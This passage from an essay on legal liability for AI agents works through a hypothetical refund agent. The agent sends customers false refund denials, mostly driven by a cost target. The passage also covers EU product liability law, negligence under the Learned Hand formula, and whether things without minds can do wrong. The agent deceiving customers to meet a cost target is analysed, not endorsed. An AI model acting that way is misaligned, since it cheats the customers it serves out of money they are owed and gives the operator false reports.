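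To fill the gap, Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if a comparable human did them. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue.) He also wants clear misbehaviour by a model to count as enough evidence of carelessness for a jury to consider, which would help people who, like Walters, can't show what a careful developer would have done.

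This comes close to treating the model as a wrongdoer while making only its developer liable, but it doesn't entirely avoid the question of minds. A clerk who sends a false message commits fraud if she knows the truth, but not if she misread the refund policy. To decide whether a model's conduct would be fraud in a human, a court may therefore need the same evidence of what the model knew that deception researchers look for.

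Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage companies from investigating harm. A retailer that compares its refusals of large and small claims may produce evidence that its customers' lawyers could use against it. Partly for this reason, he thinks lawsuits can't replace rules that require developers to look for risks in advance.

### European law

The European Union relies more on such rules. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies before anything goes wrong but, as Gervais and Nay note, mostly leaves liability to other laws. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims by requiring courts to presume a causal link in some cases involving AI, unless the defendant showed otherwise. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025.

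The EU's new Product Liability Directive became law and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and expressly includes software. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the defect or link is likely. Courts can also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when judging whether it is defective, which narrows the gap that Matthias described.

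The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. A European customer of the refund agent would therefore have to rely on contract and consumer law to recover her money.

### The refund agent in court

The customers' simplest claim is against the retailer for the refunds themselves. The retailer owed them the money before the model wrote to them, and a false message doesn't cancel a debt. It would owe up to $9,200 regardless of anyone's intention, including the refunds that the model denied through ordinary error.

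A fraud claim could bring punitive damages, but it would normally require that somebody knew the messages were false or did not care whether they were. If a court followed Gervais and Nay, it might treat the messages that depended on the cost target as intentional. Each of the 90 misled customers in the $100 group could argue that her message had an 8 in 9 chance of being one of these. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not, so all 90 might win, even though about ten of them received errors that did not depend on the target. The ten customers in the $20 group would lose. Some courts would refuse to decide a case on statistics alone.

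Negligence depends on what the retailer could have expected. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that it is careless to skip a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. If $3,000 worth of testing would have prevented the $8,000 of false denials that depended on the target, skipping it was careless if the probability was above 37.5 percent. But if the model was going to run for a year at the same rate, the loss would be $96,000, and a probability of just over 3 percent would be enough. Under strict liability, the retailer would pay whatever the probability was.

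The developer is harder to hold liable. It has no contract with the customers, and their loss is purely financial, so ordinary negligence law probably gives them no claim against it, though Ramakrishnan's new duty might. The retailer could perhaps sue the developer under the contract between them, but the developer would surely cite the cost target in its defense.

Criminal liability seems unlikely if nobody at either firm knew about the false messages. It would be more plausible if a manager saw that the model was turning away far more large claims than small ones and left the target in place. It would also be more plausible if the retailer gave the reviewer only complaints in order to avoid finding out, since courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

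The customer who saw through the message and got her refund would probably recover nothing for the attempt to mislead her, because she didn't rely on what it said. Even customers who lost $100 might not think it worth suing individually.

### What the law proves about wrongness

Judges apply the standard of reasonable care every day without settling what went on in the defendant's mind. This is good evidence that people can judge conduct by an outward standard and agree on one well enough to use it. It counts against the view that mind-less morality must be unworkable because it ignores intentions.

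These cases are much weaker evidence that something without a mind can do wrong. The defendant in each is a person or a firm, and duties can guide both. When a tiger mauls a visitor, the keeper is liable, but no court finds that the tiger breached a duty. Even Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would apply to the developer, not the model.

Someone can be liable without having done wrong. A company that blasts rock with every possible precaution may still have to pay for a neighbour's cracked wall. Courts can have good reasons for this, such as compensating the neighbour and encouraging the company to blast less often, even if the company behaved well.

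Courts usually consider the defendant's state of mind when a verdict is supposed to express condemnation. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man had taken old bomb casings from a government firing range and said he thought they were abandoned. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial court had not required the prosecution to prove criminal intent. This supports critics of mind-less morality, at least as evidence that people connect condemnation with intention.

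Similarly, a civil court could make the man who took the wrong coat return it or pay for it, however innocent his mistake, but he wouldn't be guilty of theft. Neither result settles whether he did anything wrong.
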